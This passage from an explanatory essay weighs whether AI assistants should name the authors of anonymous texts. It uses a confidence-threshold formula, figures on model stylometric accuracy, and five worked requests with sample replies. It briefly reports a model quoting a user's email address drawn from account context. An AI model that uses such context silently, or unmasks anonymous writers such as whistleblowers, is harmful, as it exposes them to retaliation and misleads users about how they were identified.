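An assistant could instead name the likeliest author, state a calibrated confidence and give evidence that the user can check. Supporters of this approach can argue that a blanket refusal places the same restriction on historians as on stalkers. It also leaves users to rely on their own suspicions, which may be worse than an honest estimate. If an employee already suspects a colleague of writing a nasty note, an assistant that explains why the evidence is weak could prevent a false accusation. OpenAI's 2025 rules partly support this approach. They recommend citing sources for personal information where possible, and they list expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from inaccurate claims about people.

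A Techdirt reader got roughly this kind of answer when he asked Claude about one of his own comments. Claude placed the writer among technology-minded commentators on civil liberties and said the style was closest to that of Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, "or someone who reads him heavily". The reader had followed the site for more than 15 years, so Claude was right about the group and about the alternative it offered, but the only person it named was Masnick. An even better answer would have left his name out, since the evidence pointed to a group of readers.

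Checkable evidence is more useful for signed texts than for unsigned ones. If the assistant links to a signed copy of a poem, the user can confirm who wrote it in a minute. When a text was never signed, the user can usually confirm only that the named person fits the clues, and many other people may fit them too. The evidence also helps someone who wants to track the writer down.

A developer can measure an assistant's calibration on signed essays or volunteers' reviews, but has few genuine whistleblower complaints with verified authors to test it on. A stated confidence of 80% may therefore be least reliable for the texts where a mistake would do the most damage.

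### Does refusing still protect anyone?

Some people doubt that refusals will matter for long. Piper predicted in April 2026 that companies would be able to identify who wrote detailed reviews on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, "within a year or two". She calls this predictable but not good, and wants to warn anonymous writers before it happens to them. Techdirt expects AI analysis of writing style to spread because it is quick and cheap, even if the results are unreliable. People may use a doubtful name as a starting point for investigating further.

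The strongest version of this argument is that refusals could make anonymous writers feel safer than they are. If Claude declines to name an author, a manager can try another assistant or download an open-weight model, whose makers can't add refusals to copies that people already have. An employee who has seen Claude decline may not realise this. Supporters of this view would rather companies warned writers and developed defences.

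The existing defences are weak, though. Piper suggests writing in a very different style or having an AI rewrite everything. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from about 17% to 10%. Of 34 story writers it knew very well, it named 32 before their stories were rewritten and 27 or 28 afterwards. Warning people also doesn't help those whose anonymous posts are already online.

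A few companies could still protect many people for now by having their models refuse to name authors. On the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right about six times as often as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in that test. If the leading companies' models reliably declined, a curious manager would have to rely on much weaker tools. That protection will shrink as open-weight models improve, and nobody has measured how well the newest ones identify authors.

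Small obstacles most protect people whom nobody would go to much trouble to find. One of Schneier's readers observed that a determined investigator could always follow up the clues in someone's posts, and that AI mainly changes things for targets who weren't worth the effort before. When a commenter on Techdirt's article predicted that losing anonymity would matter less than people fear, another replied that people who previously didn't care enough to look someone up can now get the answer in seconds. An assistant's refusal would give these casual users a reason to stop.

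Someone can also accept Piper's prediction and want assistants to decline, just as someone who expects burglary to become easier may still not want a locksmith to open a stranger's door. The prediction does weaken the case for refusals that greatly burden legitimate users, because those refusals will continue to burden users as they become less protective.

### When is a guess worth the risk?

Suppose a right name brings a benefit $B$ and a wrong name does harm $H$. If the assistant's name has probability $p$ of being right, naming does more good than harm on average when

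$$pB-(1-p)H>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{H}{B+H}$$

This works like the threshold in training that penalises wrong answers, except that here the penalty comes from the consequences for people.

The formula leaves out the harm that a right name can do. Call this harm $C$. The benefit of a right answer is then $B-C$, and when $C$ is smaller than $B$ the threshold becomes

$$p>\frac{H}{B-C+H}$$

The table shows the confidence an assistant needs in different cases.

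| Harm of a wrong name | A right name does no harm | A right name does half as much harm as good | A right name does at least as much harm as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit | 50% | 67% | No confidence is enough |
| 9 times the benefit | 90% | 95% | No confidence is enough |
| 99 times the benefit | 99% | 99.5% | No confidence is enough |

If naming a whistleblower would do more harm than good, as in the last column, the assistant should decline even if it is certain who wrote the text.

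Better calibration can't solve the whole problem. Suppose an assistant names someone for each of 100 anonymous complaints and is right 30 times. If it states 30% confidence every time, it is well calibrated, but a manager can't tell which 30 names are right. Suppose the developer then improves it so that it gives 90% confidence to 30 names, 27 of which are right, and about 4% to the other 70, three of which are right. The assistant is still well calibrated and no more accurate, but the manager can now see which names are probably right.

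A reckless manager who used to accuse everyone the assistant named would have accused 70 innocent people. If that manager now acts only on names given at 90%, only three innocent people are accused, but so are 27 of the 30 real authors. A cautious manager who would never act on 30% used to accuse nobody. With the improved assistant, this manager also accuses 27 real authors and three innocent people. The improvement protects bystanders from reckless managers but makes the assistant much more dangerous to the people who wrote the complaints.

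The formula also ignores fairness. It adds up benefits and harms as if they fell on the same person, but the manager gets the benefit and the employee loses the job. Supporters of refusal can reasonably argue that no benefit to the manager, however large, would justify this. The assistant also can't calculate an exact threshold, because it has to estimate $B$, $C$ and $H$ without knowing what the user will do with the name. It can at least recognise requests in which a correct name would probably do serious harm.

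### Five requests

**A famous poem.** A user pastes in a sonnet about a ruined statue in the desert and asks who wrote it. A good reply would be:

> This is "Ozymandias" by Percy Bysshe Shelley. It first appeared in *The Examiner* in January 1818, and Shelley included it in a collection the following year.

Everyone can accept this answer, which the user can check against any edition of Shelley. The poem first appeared under a pen name, but Shelley later published it as his own, so naming him reveals no secret. People would disagree if a living poet had published the poem under a pseudonym and never claimed it. Supporters of refusal would have the assistant give only the pseudonym, while someone who favours naming authors when there is evidence might see little harm in adding the poet's real name.

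A historian has an unsigned 300-word letter from 1788 supporting the US Constitution. A dealer attributes it to James Madison, and the historian asks an assistant whether Alexander Hamilton is more likely to have written it.

> The letter fits Madison better than Hamilton, mainly because it uses "whilst", which Madison preferred. But it is short, and many other people supported the Constitution, so I think Madison is only a possible author. The handwriting and the letter's previous owners would be better evidence than its style.

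Even supporters of refusal can accept this, because it would unmask no living person. A wrong name could still lead a buyer to overpay for the letter or later scholars to repeat the mistake. Supporters of naming might want the assistant to give its confidence as a percentage, but the developer would first need to test its calibration on short 18th-century letters. If the letter were from 1968 and its author might still be alive, supporters of refusal would want the assistant to decline. Others would first ask whether it was a letter to a newspaper or a confession.

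**An anonymous workplace review.** A manager pastes in a Glassdoor review and a list of 40 employees, and asks which of them wrote it.

> I won't guess who wrote this review or say whether a particular employee did. You don't need to know who wrote it to look into its complaints about unpaid overtime and a supervisor who shouts at staff. If you think the review breaks the site's rules, you can report it to the site.

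If the assistant names someone, the employee could lose their job, or a colleague could if the name is wrong. Someone who generally favours naming authors can agree that this is an exception, because being more confident in the name wouldn't remove the harm. A refusal may not stop a determined manager, who can open another assistant, but a manager who was only curious may read the reply and investigate the overtime.

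Supporters of refusal and supporters of naming disagree more sharply if the review contains a credible threat to kill the supervisor, because the benefit of naming the right person is then very large. Supporters of refusal would have the assistant tell the manager to contact the police, who can ask the site for its records. Supporters of naming would answer that this may take too long. But a guess could lead the manager to pursue the wrong employee while the person who made the threat goes unnoticed.

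**A student essay under suspicion.** A teacher pastes in an essay by a student called Sam and asks who really wrote it.

> I can't tell whether Sam wrote this, because I have nothing else by Sam to compare it with. The prose reads more like a person's than an AI's, but I could be wrong. You could ask Sam to show you drafts and explain the argument. If you suspect copying, I can search for earlier versions of particular passages.

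Sam has signed the essay, so checking that claim doesn't unmask an anonymous writer. Under all of the positions, the assistant should decline to name another student as a possible ghostwriter unless it has strong, checkable grounds, because doing so would create a new suspect from little evidence. The positions differ on the sentence about AI. Supporters of naming with evidence would include it because the best models are now good at this task, and would want the reply to give a tested error rate. A more cautious developer would leave it out, since a teacher may remember the verdict and forget the warning. Others would say that many teachers already use AI detectors, so an assistant that explains the limits of a result may do more good than one that withholds it.

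**A user's own draft.** A nurse has written an anonymous article about safety failures at her hospital. Before publishing, she pastes it into the chat and asks whether the assistant can tell who she is.

> I won't name a possible author, because I can't confirm that this draft is yours. Your account of the March inspection and the unusual phrase in your last paragraph could each identify you to colleagues. If you have published a lot under your own name, an AI model may also recognise your style. To check how well I know your name, you can ask me in a separate chat, without pasting in the draft.

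This is the hardest case for supporters of refusal, because the person who might be exposed is the one asking. If assistants had always declined, Piper wouldn't have found out that Claude recognised her unpublished work, and she couldn't have warned anyone else. Someone who, like her, doesn't want writers to be caught by surprise would want the assistant to answer this nurse directly.

But her manager could paste in the published article and claim to have written it. Asking the user for a name first doesn't help, because the manager could enter a suspect's name and see whether the assistant confirms it. Even the model reply carries some risk, because it shows a hostile reader which details to look at. A developer could reduce the risk by offering a separate test for people who can prove their identity, but a whistleblower may not want to give an AI company that proof.

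The assistant may also know who the nurse is from her account, as when Claude Code quoted a user's email address in the early run by Desai and colleagues. She could then wrongly conclude that her writing style identified her. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants its models to distinguish what a user told them from what they inferred, and to answer questions about their use of context fully and accurately. An assistant following this guidance would tell the nurse whether it had used her account information, so that she knows whether a stranger with only the article could get the same answer.
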